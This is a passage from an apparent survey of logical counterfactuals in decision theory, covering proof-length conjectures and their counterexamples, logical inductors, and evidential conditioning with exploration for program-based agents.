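The proof-searching predictor has no such rule. To calculate what the predictor would do if A took both boxes, the agent would need a theory of how the result of the search varies with A's output. But arithmetic describes the search and also determines A's output. A programmer could add an assumption that the search succeeds exactly when A takes one box. That assumption would be as definite as the logistic equation, but harder to check. A biologist who has chosen the wrong equation can find out by counting rabbits, because a large population of whole rabbits can follow a smooth curve closely. No similar check is available for A, since a program that takes one box doesn't approximately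 take two.

### Would a rule of thumb be enough?

An agent might not need to judge every conditional correctly to choose well. Suppose Williamson is right, and the five-and-ten agent accepts "if A() were 10, U would pay 10" and rejects "if A() were 10, U would pay 0". If it then takes the ten, A() really is 10, and the conditional it rejected is false on everyone's account. Only the conditionals about taking the five are counterpossibles. If it accepts that the five would pay 5 and rejects that the five would pay a million, Williamson will say that the rejection is a mistake, but the agent still gets the 10.

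Williamson's rule only transfers a verdict from the supposition to the conditional. The agent still has to reach that verdict, and McLoone and colleagues note that Williamson says very little about how people do so. In the Hobbes example people rely on what they know about children, and in the rabbit example they rely on the equation.

Dohrn's explanation of how we sort Jenny's cases gives a more explicit rule. We accept "if X were the case, Y would be the case" when an argument leads from X to Y whether or not X is possible, and we reject it when such an argument leads from X to "not Y" and none leads from X to Y. For example, we accept that if √2 were rational, it would be a ratio of two whole numbers, because every rational number is one, and that holds whether or not √2 is rational.

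The rule allows the conclusion that U would pay 10 if A() were 10, because this follows from U's code. But it may also allow the conclusion that U would pay 0. Dohrn, following Carrie Jenkins, counts a reason as independent of X's impossibility if someone who doesn't yet accept that X is impossible could accept it. The five-and-ten agent is in that position when it finds the spurious proof, which starts from the code of the two programs and doesn't assume that A() differs from 10. The rule therefore rules out neither conclusion. A stricter rule would allow only premises that would still hold if A() were 10. This would exclude the spurious proof, because A's code and arithmetic together imply that A() is 5. But to apply the stricter rule, the agent would already have to know what would still hold if A() were 10.

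People avoid this problem partly by stopping early. Someone who thinks about Hobbes stops once she has considered the children, and never derives that 0 = 1. A mathematician who supposes there is a largest prime continues until she reaches a contradiction. If an agent holds its code and arithmetic fixed and reasons for long enough, it will derive every possible payment for the action it doesn't take. A rule of thumb for such an agent would have to include a stopping point, and the agent's answer would then depend on which payment it derived first.

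## Ordering by proof length

An agent that reasons from an impossible supposition derives some conclusions sooner than others. In May 2015, participants in a decision theory workshop at MIRI tried to use this order to identify the supposition's real consequences. They ordered conclusions by proof length, the size of a conclusion's shortest proof in a fixed proof system.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

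Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, stated the idea as a conjecture that, for any two sentences φ and ψ, ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not ψ". The participants looked for a counterexample, found none, and began calling the conjecture the "Trolljecture".

One of Garrabrant's examples shows why the conjecture is plausible. 3SAT is a standard version of the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true. If it had a fast algorithm, P would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. The proof is a textbook reduction. Now suppose that P does not equal NP and that someone eventually proves it. "If 3SAT had a fast algorithm, P would not equal NP" would then have a proof too, but that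 proof would ignore the supposition about 3SAT and contain the whole argument that P and NP differ, which is presumably very long. The conjecture relies on proofs that use the supposition being shorter than proofs that ignore it.

The conjecture also gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. The proof that U would pay 10 if A() were 10 needs one line of U's code, whereas the spurious proof that U would pay 0 needs Löb's theorem.

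Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal. He had no definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence, and relied on examples that people agree on. He provisionally took "much shorter" to mean about half as long, because with an unspecified function instead, no single pair of sentences could refute the conjecture. He also didn't fix the proof system. A stronger theory might prove "φ implies not ψ" in a few lines when PA can't prove it at all, and that short proof might be the reason people don't accept ψ as a consequence of φ. Garrabrant didn't want such a case to count against the conjecture.

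The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, and one early reader objected that its converse fails. Suppose that 52 × 63 were 3126 (it is 3276). It seems to follow that 51 × 63 would be 3063, which is 63 less. But direct multiplication gives 3213, which proves that 51 × 63 is not 3063. The two proofs are about equally short, so the conjecture doesn't settle the question, though most people have an answer. An agent that relied on the conjecture might be unable to assign a payoff to some of its options.

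Another participant tested whether provable implication behaves like a causal counterfactual. In 1998, David Galles and Judea Pearl gave three axioms for the counterfactuals of causal models. Provable implication satisfies two of them: supposing x makes x true, and if supposing x makes w true, then supposing w as well changes nothing. It can violate the third, reversibility, which requires that if x and w together would bring about y, and x and y together would bring about w, then x alone would bring about y. For example, two programs might provably make the same move while PA proves nothing about which move it is. If x has nothing to do with either program, then x together with one program's cooperation implies the other's, but x alone implies neither. Galles and Pearl avoid such cases by assuming that their equations always have exactly one solution, but there is no such guarantee about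 what PA can prove.

### The consistency example

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which he presents in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The agent and its environment are:

```
U():  if A() = 1:
          if PA is consistent, return 10
          otherwise, return 0
      otherwise, return 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
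      otherwise, return 2
```

No computer could run this code, because no computation can confirm that PA is consistent or that some sentence has no proof. But the code defines two numbers, and PA can prove statements about them.

Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, and if it is, A never finds the proof it searches for. If it did, A would return 1, and PA could prove this from A's code. PA would then prove that U() = 10, and hence that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory. So A takes action 2 and gets 5. If it had taken action 1, the payoff would have depended only on whether PA is consistent, so it seems A would have got 10.

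PA nevertheless proves that action 1 yields 0. A slightly condensed version of the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that A() = 1. By A's code, PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that this proof exists and that A returns 1 because of it. So PA proves that A() = 1.
3. Combining the two, PA proves that U() = 10. By U's code, this means that PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, which PA can itself prove, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent.
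5. By U's code, U() = 0.

PA does not prove the rival implication, that if A() = 1 then U() is not 0. If it proved both implications, it would prove that A() is not 1. That would amount to proving that some sentence has no proof, which a consistent PA can't do. Since only the implication to U() = 0 has a proof, a payment of 0 is a legitimate consequence of taking action 1 on Garrabrant's conjecture. By the same reasoning, so is the inconsistency of PA. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure what action 1 would have paid and give some probability to both 0 and 10. He is surprised that a theory of counterfactuals should be certain of the less intuitive answer.

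Benja Fallenstein pointed out a similar case. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it. The agent should take action 1, but a proof-searching agent takes action 2 because PA proves that action 1 would yield 0.

Eisenstat considered whether the right counterfactual might depend on what someone knows. We know that PA is consistent whatever A does. Someone who reasons only in PA can't prove this, so they might think A controls whether PA is consistent. He was not satisfied with this defence. If PA were merely too weak to settle what action 1 would yield, we would expect it to prove neither answer, but it proves the wrong one.

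He locates the problem in step 1, which goes from the action back to its cause. A takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so someone who learned that A had taken action 1 could rightly infer that the search had succeeded. But the counterfactual is about what the action would lead to, and the reasoning in PA uses the action as evidence about its causes. Eisenstat says that logic does not yet have a good analogue of cutting the incoming links in a causal graph.

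The example also works when both implications have proofs. Eisenstat describes a version in which A searches only for proofs up to n symbols long. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA now also proves that action 1 yields 10, because a simulation of A in PA shows that A returns 2, which makes the implication vacuously true. But any such proof must be longer than n symbols, since A would have acted on a shorter one. The wrong implication, that action 1 yields 0, therefore has the shorter proof, and the gap can be made as large as desired by increasing n.

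### Comparing proofs from inconsistent axioms

The conjecture came back in a different form in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. It starts from a set of axioms, S, which includes the supposition. The distance d(φ) from S to a sentence φ is the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of φ is then:

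```
value(φ)  =  d(not φ) / ( d(not φ) + d(φ) )
```

| Shortest proof of φ | Shortest proof of not φ | Value of φ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 symbols | none | 1 |
| 100 symbols | 9,900 symbols | 0.99 |
| 500 symbols | 500 symbols | 0.5 |
| 9,900 symbols | 100 symbols | 0.01 |

If S is consistent, every sentence it proves has value 1 and every sentence it refutes has value 0. If S is inconsistent, it proves every sentence and its negation, but their shortest proofs usually differ in length, and the value depends on that difference.

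Ordering by proof length gives the right answer in the consistency example if S contains PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and the supposition that A() = 1. PA and the supposition alone don't produce a contradiction. Together they prove that PA is inconsistent, and a payment of 0 gets value 1. Adding the consistency statement makes S contradictory, so both payments have proofs and the lengths of those proofs matter. The proof that U pays 10 needs only U's code and the two added axioms. The shortest proof that U pays 0 seems to need Gödel's theorem, which would make it much longer. If the proof that U pays 10 took 200 symbols and the shortest proof that it doesn't took 19,800, a payment of 10 would have value 0.99.

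This repair fits Garrabrant's remark about proof systems. PA can't prove that action 1 would yield 10, but PA with the extra axiom proves it in a few lines, and that short proof is why people think 10 is the right answer.

The revived conjecture applies the repair N times, first adding to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, then adding the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. It covers agents and environments whose code refers only to what such theories prove. According to the conjecture, for large enough N, the correct payoff of an action is the one that gets a high value when S is the Nth theory plus the supposition that the agent takes that action.

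The values become less informative when the supposition is easy to refute. If the shortest contradiction from S has length k, every value lies between 1/(k + 2) and (k + 1)/(k + 2). With a contradiction of length 8, for example, no value is below 0.1 or above 0.9. This seems right for some cases. A mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what would hold if Fermat's last theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but can say little about what would hold if 1 + 1 were 3. It seems wrong for naive set theory, the early theory that Bertrand Russell showed to be contradictory. Its contradiction is short, yet mathematicians reasoned coherently from its axioms until they noticed it. One participant in the post's discussion suggested measuring distance by how long a particular reasoner takes to find a proof. That would account for the set theorists' reasoning, but different reasoners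 would then have different counterfactuals.

At most one payoff per action can have a value well above 2/3, if the payoffs are easy to prove different. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction takes 900 symbols. Proofs that an action's payoff is 10 and that it is 0 would together give a contradiction, so at least one of them takes at least about 450 symbols. Disproving that payoff takes at most about 900, because anything follows from a contradiction, so its value is at most about 900/(450 + 900), or 2/3.

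The values don't always add up like probabilities, though. If they did, the value of φ would equal the value of "φ and ψ" plus the value of "φ and not ψ". This holds approximately when φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof much shorter than the shortest proof of a contradiction, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose proving a contradiction takes at least 600 symbols, proving φ takes 300, and proving an independent sentence θ takes 200. Let ψ be "φ and θ", which takes about 500. Then φ has value 600/900, or 0.67. But "φ and ψ" has value 600/1,100, or 0.55, and "φ and not ψ" has at least 200/800, or 0.25, so their sum is at least 0.80. An agent that weighted payoffs by these values could change its estimate of an option just by splitting one outcome into two.

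The revived conjecture also didn't cover how an agent should use the values. It was about third-person counterfactuals, those of an outside observer. An agent that used the values on itself would have to find the shortest proofs of each payoff and its negation, which would require ruling out all shorter proofs. Participants also discussed the predictor who fills box B only if she finds a short enough proof that the agent takes one box. Supposing that the agent takes one box doesn't establish that such a proof exists. One participant guessed that "box B is full" and "box B is empty" would each get a value of about 1/2.

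### An unrelated hard question

Eisenstat then found a second counterexample, to a slightly stronger version of the conjecture. This version adds to PA the axiom that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. According to an update to the original post, the version in that post also fails.

Let X be an arithmetical statement that is hard to settle, so that neither X nor its negation has a proof shorter than L, even with the soundness axiom. An example might be the claim that some extremely remote decimal digit of π is even. The agent and the environment are:

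```
U():  if A() = a and X is true,   return 10
      if A() = a and X is false,  return 0
      otherwise,                  return 5

A():  if PA has a proof, shorter than L, of "A() = a → U() = 10",
          return a
      otherwise, return b
```

The agent's search could succeed only if X had a short proof. X has none, so the search fails, and the agent returns b and gets 5. Returning a would have got it 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false.

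We now add the axiom that A() = a. Given A's code, it follows that PA has a short proof that U pays 10 if A() = a. By soundness, the proved statement is true, so U pays 10. This argument takes only a few lines and does not depend on X. A proof that U pays 0 would presumably be about as long as L, because a shorter one would give a short proof that X is false. So a payment of 10 gets a value close to 1 whether X is true or false. The same argument works if we swap "true" and "false" in U's code, so the value is again close to 1, although returning a must pay 0 in one of the two versions.

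The short proof again reasons from the action to the successful search that would have caused it. One participant at first defended the result on this ground, arguing that if the agent returns a, there must have been a short proof, so X would be true in the counterfactual case. The participant then noticed that this kind of reasoning had defeated the original conjecture, and considered replacing the agent's code wherever it appears in U with the supposed action, much like treating A as an oracle inside U. But this replacement misses a different program that chooses by checking the same mathematical fact as the agent. Linking the two requires reasoning from the agent's action to the fact, and from the fact to the other program's action. The participant therefore kept the revived conjecture as the best candidate so far, and accepted the drawback that it involves reasoning a short way backwards.

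This is a dilemma for anyone who wants FDT to cooperate with programs that are merely similar to the agent. An agent that may infer mathematical facts from its own supposed action will sometimes seem to control a digit of π, but without such inferences it loses its links with every program that isn't an obvious copy. Proof length can't separate the inference about the other program from the inference about the digit, since both proofs can be short. Eisenstat later said that there was nothing deep about his second counterexample, because statements that are hard to evaluate are easy to generate.

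### Values that are not probabilities

A later proposal, counterfactual induction, uses proof length to set prices in a kind of betting market. It modifies logical inductors, whose probabilities no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. Once bettors in an ordinary logical inductor come to regard a statement as false, its price becomes extremely low, and they can then manipulate the probabilities conditional on it with very little money. Counterfactual induction instead treats "the value of φ supposing S" as basic, where S is a finite set of sentences that may be inconsistent.

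The obvious definition of φ's value is the length of the shortest refutation of S and φ together, divided by the length of the shortest refutation of S alone. If adding φ makes the refutation much shorter, its value is low. But if φ is unrelated to S, adding φ or its negation doesn't shorten the refutation, so both get a value of 1. Their values should add up to 1, and if they don't, bets on φ never settle at a stable price.

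The proposal therefore uses the ratio only as an upper limit. Any assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 is acceptable if it meets these conditions:

- The value of φ is at most the length of the shortest refutation of S and φ, divided by the length of the shortest refutation of S. For this last length, the refutation may use for free any one sentence that follows from S by the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
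- Sentences that are equivalent given S, by that same simple logic, have equal values.
- The values of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.
- S itself has value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

The values of φ and "not φ" sum to 1, so an upper limit on one gives a lower limit on the other. Suppose the shortest refutation of S, with the free sentence allowed, takes 1,000 symbols. If S and φ have a refutation of 100 symbols, the value of φ is at most 0.1. If the shortest refutation of S and "not φ" takes 950, the value of "not φ" is at most 0.95, so the value of φ is at least 0.05. For another sentence, both refutations might take the full 1,000 symbols. The limits then allow any value from 0 to 1, and the conditions do not determine the agent's payoff for that option.

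When the proposal appeared, there was a proof that some assignment always meets the first four conditions, at least when S doesn't contradict itself by simple logic alone, but it was difficult to prove that the fifth is compatible with them. The proposal also needed a convention for measuring proofs that lets a refutation of φ and a refutation of ψ be joined into a refutation of "φ or ψ" no longer than the two together. Even with this convention, a specific claim can have a higher value than a vaguer claim that follows from it, because a complicated sentence may be harder to refute than a simple one.

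The values need not form a probability distribution. Take four events, exactly one of which will happen, and give the value 1/2 to every set of one, two or three of them. Each set and its complement add up to 1, as the third condition requires, and the value of an "or" is never more than the sum of its parts' values. But the values of the four single events add up to 2. If market prices had to form a probability distribution, someone could sell one share in each of the four statements of the form "one of these three events will happen". Each event appears in three of the statements, so the prices would add up to 3. The shares would be worth only 1/2 each, or 2 in total, so the seller would make a sure profit of 1.

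If the four events were payments of $0, $10, $20 and $30, an agent that multiplied each payment by the value assigned to it and added the results would get $30, the best possible payment, although it has no more reason to expect $30 than $0. Dividing by the sum of the values, which is 2, would give $15 instead, but that rule doesn't follow from the five conditions.

### Proof length as time

Physical counterfactuals are easier than logical ones partly because causes come before their effects. Jack Gallagher suggested, in the proposal discussed in *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals*, that logic might have its own kind of time, in which influence runs only forwards. One would observe a theorem at time k if its shortest proof has length k. Gallagher combined this with a technique for "censoring" a set of possibly contradictory axioms, which derives their consequences step by step while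 forcing the result to stay consistent.

Roughly, the five-and-ten agent would start by adopting "A() = 10" and very early derive that U pays 10. Deriving from its own code that A() is 5 would take much longer, and by then it would already have accepted the opposite. It would therefore never reach the contradiction, and the payment of 10 would stand.

Daniel Satanove objected that other ways of timing theorems would work equally well. Someone could delay every proof of a statement of the form "a + b = c" by one step, or stretch the whole scale in any way that preserves the order of the theorems. Using proof length also assumes that the agent works through all proofs in order of length, whereas most reasoners search in a more directed way. He concluded that the order describes how an agent learns theorems and isn't a basic feature of mathematics.

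Eisenstat agreed that putting some facts before others is sensible in his first example, but he was pessimistic about defining such an order in general. An order based on what the agent knows causes trouble in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, because the agent has to suppose changes in things it can already see, and its knowledge alone can't put those things after its decision. An order that holds for everyone would put one multiplication objectively before another, which he found absurd. He did see a connection between a fact being easy to prove, depending on few other facts while many depend on it, and coming early in the order. He regarded the revived conjecture as one attempt to make that connection precise.

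Garrabrant showed in *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* that a wide class of theories based on an order in time, a similarity ranking or a dependence graph are equivalent. He considers functions that take each sentence to the world we should imagine when we suppose it, where a world is any set of sentences, consistent or not. One kind of function picks the best world, according to some ranking, in which the sentence is true. Another kind traces the effects of the sentence through a graph without loops. Garrabrant proved that the two kinds contain exactly the same functions.

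The proof uses cycles. Suppose φ holds in the world for ψ, and ψ holds in the world for φ. If a ranking determines both worlds, each was available when the other was chosen, so neither can rank higher, and since ties aren't allowed, they must be the same world. A graph without loops also forces them to be the same, because influence can't run from φ to ψ and back. So one clear case of two sentences that are consequences of each other but lead to different worlds would show that no ranking and no such graph gives the correct counterfactuals. Garrabrant left open whether such a case exists. A reader added that the ranking can be understood as the time at which a world first diverges from the actual one, which makes the equivalence with a temporal order easier to see.

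The theorem doesn't help us choose among rankings. Another reader proposed building the graph from a particular theorem-proving program, with arrows to each theorem from the statements used in the program's first proof of it. This graph includes every theorem but no false sentences. If the program instead starts from a false supposition, it will soon prove a contradiction and then every other sentence.

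A further proposal treats sentences as a network, linking two sentences if a single rule turns one into the other. A proof is a path through this network that starts from a trivial truth. To suppose that a theorem is false, the proposal cuts a set of sentences that every path to the conclusion has to cross, replaces some of them with their negations, and follows the remaining links. Changing only one sentence isn't enough, since another path could reach the same result through its double negation. To change the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, for example, the cut would have to cross both the running totals and the shortcut that halves 100 × 101. The proposal lacks a way to get from a single supposition, such as "A() = 10", to the right set of cuts. It may still explain why stopping early often gives sensible answers. If the supposition lies closer to the conclusion than the axioms do, a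 short search finds the path from the supposition first.

### Which proofs to count

All of these measures depend on the proof system, and the choice of system can matter a great deal even in the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose we want to write 0 or 1 on each side of a triangle so that the two numbers meeting at each corner have an odd sum. This is impossible, because adding the three corner sums counts each side twice and gives an even total, while three odd numbers have an odd total. Tseitin formulas state the same kind of puzzle for larger networks.

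Fleming and Pitassi (2021), in *Reflections on Proof Complexity and Counting Principles*, review how hard it is to refute Tseitin formulas. In Resolution, the system behind most automated theorem provers for propositional logic, the only rule infers "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". Alasdair Urquhart proved that for well-connected networks, the shortest Resolution refutation grows exponentially with the number of points. One reason is that Resolution needs 2^(k−1) clauses to state that a sum of k variables is odd, which is more than a million clauses for 21 variables. Daniel Dadush and Samarth Tiwari showed that, contrary to a widely held belief, Tseitin formulas are easy for Cutting Planes, a system that reasons with inequalities.

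An agent that supposed such a formula could explore it at length before reaching a contradiction in Resolution, but would reach one much sooner in Cutting Planes, so its values would depend on the proof system. There is probably no single system in which every such truth has a short proof. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that one exists only if NP equals co-NP, which would mean that whenever a "yes" answer to some type of question is quick to check, a "no" answer is too. Most computer scientists doubt that NP equals co-NP.

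The counterexamples are less sensitive to the choice of notation. In the unlimited version of the consistency example, PA proves one implication and not the other, whatever the notation for its proofs. In the limited version, the length of one proof grows with the logarithm of n and the length of the other must exceed n, so a new notation could reverse the comparison only by shortening some proofs enormously. Changing the theory can change the result, since adding the axiom that PA is consistent was enough to restore the correct payment.

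This fix can also fail when the agent learns true theorems. A commenter on the revived conjecture noted that mathematicians add important theorems to their starting point as they discover them, which shortens later proofs without changing what is provable. If the agent adds Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to its axioms, the proof that U would pay 0 no longer has to establish that theorem. That proof might shrink from 19,800 symbols to 600, while the proof that U would pay 10 stays at 200. The value of a payment of 10 would then drop from 0.99 to 0.75. If further lemmas brought the two proofs to the same length, it would drop to 0.5, and action 1 would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as action 2.

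## Conditioning on logical uncertainty instead

Similarity rankings, dependence graphs and proof lengths are all attempts to say what would follow from a false mathematical statement. An agent might not need one if it chooses before it knows that the statement is false. While the five-and-ten agent is still calculating, it doesn't know whether it will return 5 or 10. It can ask how likely U is to pay 10 given that it returns 10, which is an ordinary conditional probability:

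```
P( U() = 10 | A() = 10 )  =  P( A() = 10 and U() = 10 ) / P( A() = 10 )
```

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking that action. This is evidential decision theory (EDT), with probabilities for mathematical statements as well as physical events. The agent never supposes that its function has an output it knows to be wrong, and the conditional probabilities are well defined as long as the agent gives every option a nonzero probability.

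### Uncertainty that calculation can remove

The proposal relies on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or calculation already settles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates it with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure what it will print because its input came from a coin toss we didn't see, or because it prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't worked that out. We have to look at the coin to remove the first uncertainty, but we can remove the second just by thinking.

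A classical probability function cannot represent this second kind. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because arithmetic settles every digit of π. A classical reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 is 2. Similarly, if A returns 5, a classical agent that knows A's code must give "A() = 10" a probability of 0, so it knows its choice before making it and the fraction above is 0/0.

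Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking in 1967, relaxed the rule so that it applies only once someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this doesn't tell a reasoner what probabilities to assign before the proof, which is when a deliberating agent needs them.

### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. Each day a reasoner sets a price for every statement in some formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. For example, it might publish on day n every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

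A trader is a program that uses the day's number and all the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell, with the aim of profiting from bad prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings on a given day, we consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to statements that fits the theorems published so far and the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

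Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem is published, she risks 50 cents a day. After that, every share she buys is certain to be worth $1, so she gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any process that publishes theorems, a computer can calculate prices that meet this condition.

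The traders' strategies must respond continuously to prices. Otherwise, no price would balance the market for a statement like "This statement's price today is below 50 cents", because traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. With continuous strategies, traders shift gradually from buying to selling, so there is always a price at which they do neither. This matters for an agent that chooses by looking at its own probabilities, because the statement "A() = 10" is then partly a statement about prices.

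Many good properties follow from the ban on exploitation. The price of each statement converges, because otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying it low and selling it high. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution, with theorems at 1 and refutable statements at 0. Before then, the inductor learns patterns that it can't yet prove. If nobody can efficiently predict remote digits of π, it gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. If exactly one of three statements is true in each of a series of cases, it learns to make their probabilities add up to about 1, even when it can't tell which one is true.

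Conditioning an inductor on a statement gives another inductor, for the theory with that statement added as an axiom. So conditioning on "A() = 10" should be as good as learning it, provided the enlarged theory is consistent, as the guarantees assume. If A returns 5, a theory that describes A's code and also contains "A() = 10" is inconsistent, so the guarantees don't apply.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore claim nothing about the inductor's beliefs on impossible suppositions. Their example is Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians could sensibly suppose false until someone proved it in 1994. They think an inductor's beliefs from before such a proof are probably sensible too, but they have no theorem showing this. On any particular day, its conditional probabilities can be absurd. If it hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two statements, it might assign a probability of 0.01 to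 one of them and 0.12 to both together. Dividing the second number by the first would give a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 1.

### Comparing the options

Suppose that, partway through its deliberation, the five-and-ten agent has these probabilities:

| | U pays 0 | U pays 5 | U pays 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A returns 5 | 0.003 | 0.294 | 0.003 | 0.300 |
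| A returns 10 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.679 | 0.700 |

The agent's expected payoff is (0.294 × 5 + 0.003 × 10) / 0.3 = 5 given that it returns 5, and (0.007 × 5 + 0.679 × 10) / 0.7 = 9.75 given that it returns 10, so it takes the ten. The totals in the last column don't affect the comparison, because each calculation divides by its own total.

Conditioning also works well against opponents that a dependence graph handled badly. Suppose the opponent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is B, a program that uses a different method but has agreed with the agent on nearly every problem so far. The agent might give 45% to both cooperating, 45% to both defecting, and 5% to each kind of mismatch. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. Against a program whose entire code is "return cooperate", the agent is sure the opponent will cooperate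 whatever it does, so it defects for 3. No choice of shared node in a graph gave both answers, and conditioning gives them without anyone having to decide which programs count as copies.

The predictor who fills box B only if she finds a proof that the agent takes one box is no harder to handle. If a program returns "one box", a step-by-step record of its calculation can serve as a proof that it does. Provided the predictor allows long enough proofs, an agent that has learned this expects box B to be full given that it takes one box and empty given that it takes both.

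These results depend on the agent being uncertain about what B will do. If B runs faster than the agent, and the agent works out early on that B cooperates, the correlation disappears. The extra thinking has removed the agent's reason to cooperate, so it defects, and if B can foresee this, B will defect too.

### An argument from losing bets

Demski defends conditioning with a betting argument in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He claims he can make a sure profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He omits the steps there, so what follows is a reconstruction.

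In a small version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and box B holds either $10 or nothing. The predictor is perfect, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Its conditional expectations are $10 for one box and $1 for both. But its counterfactual expectations hold the contents of the boxes fixed, and it thinks B has an even chance of being full, so they are $5 for one box and $6 for both. A bookie now offers bets on how much money the agent gets from the boxes.

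| | If the agent takes one box | If the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Early bet | agent pays $9 and receives the box money | agent receives $2 and pays out the box money |
| Late bet | agent receives $6 and pays out the box money | agent pays $5 and receives the box money |
| Total from the bets | −$3 | −$3 |

The bookie offers the early bets in advance and refunds whichever one doesn't apply. The right price for a refundable bet is the conditional expectation, so the agent expects to gain $1 on each. The bookie offers the late bets as an optional extra to each action. The agent values them as it values actions, by counterfactual expectation, and again expects to gain $1 on each. Whatever it chooses, the box money cancels out and it loses $3. The bets shift the value of both options equally, so they don't influence the choice.

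Foreseeing the trap doesn't help. The early bets are good, so an agent that refused them and accepted the late ones would lose $4. Its mistake is accepting the late bets, where it pays $5 for box money that turns out to be $1.

The argument assumes that the agent is still unsure of its choice when it accepts the late bet. If it were certain of taking both boxes, it would be certain that B is empty. Its counterfactual expectation for taking both would then equal its conditional expectation, $1, and the bookie couldn't profit. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend deliberating until the uncertainty is gone. This is a fair reply for an agent that can know its choice before it acts, but it is less help to a program that learns its output only by finishing the calculation.

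The argument also doesn't settle which expectation should change. In the smoking lesion case, Fiona expects smokers to have cancer, but she holds her own lesion fixed when she considers smoking, so a bookie could profit from her in the same way. She could give up smoking, but she could also reconsider her conditional probabilities. If the lesion affects her only through a craving that she has already noticed, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has it. Both expectations then favour smoking.

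Demski thinks the counterfactual expectation should give way to the conditional one, because experience can correct only the conditional one. Suppose the agent faces the small Newcomb problem every day, and one day it takes one box and gets $10. If it holds the contents fixed, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. A trader in its market who bet that taking both would pay $1 can never collect, because the agent didn't take both. Demski suspects that the agent could go on believing in the $11 forever. If bets are instead refunded when the agent doesn't take the action they concern, a trader who expects $10 from one box and $1 from both will profit whenever the agent's choice is hard to predict. Sam Eisenstat, who had favoured looser constraints on counterfactuals, came to accept the betting argument.

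Neither argument constrains the agent's beliefs about an action it is certain not to take. No bet on that action ever pays out, so a bookie can't make money from the agent's beliefs about it, however unreasonable they are.

### Actions that the agent expects not to take

Conditional probabilities can become unreliable long before anyone can disprove the statement being conditioned on. Suppose an inductor prices "A() = 10" at 0.0001 and "A() = 10 and U() = 10" at 0.00009. The probability of a payment of 10 given that A returns 10 is then 90%. A trader can reduce this to 10% by pushing the second price down to 0.00001, a change of less than a hundredth of a cent. *Counterfactual Induction* tries to prevent this cheap manipulation.

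The error can also sustain itself, because an agent that expects little from taking the ten takes the five and never sees a payment that would correct its estimate. If the price of "A() = 10" falls to exactly 0, the convention that Garrabrant and colleagues adopt makes every conditional probability on it equal to 1. They justify this by the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. The agent would then be certain both that taking the ten pays 10 and that it pays nothing, as on the vacuity thesis.

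The usual fix is to make the agent take every action sometimes. It can take any action whose probability drops below some small threshold, or it can explore by choosing at random a small fraction of the time. This keeps the probabilities being conditioned on away from 0 and gives the agent experience of every option.

Random exploration is dangerous if one of the options is a disaster. An agent that explores on 1% of its decisions by tossing a coin between two buttons, one of which is fatal, has a 99.3% chance of pressing it within 1,000 decisions. Demski would therefore have the agent experiment only when it thinks the information is worth the risk. The agent then needs some assurance that its environment has no traps it can't foresee.

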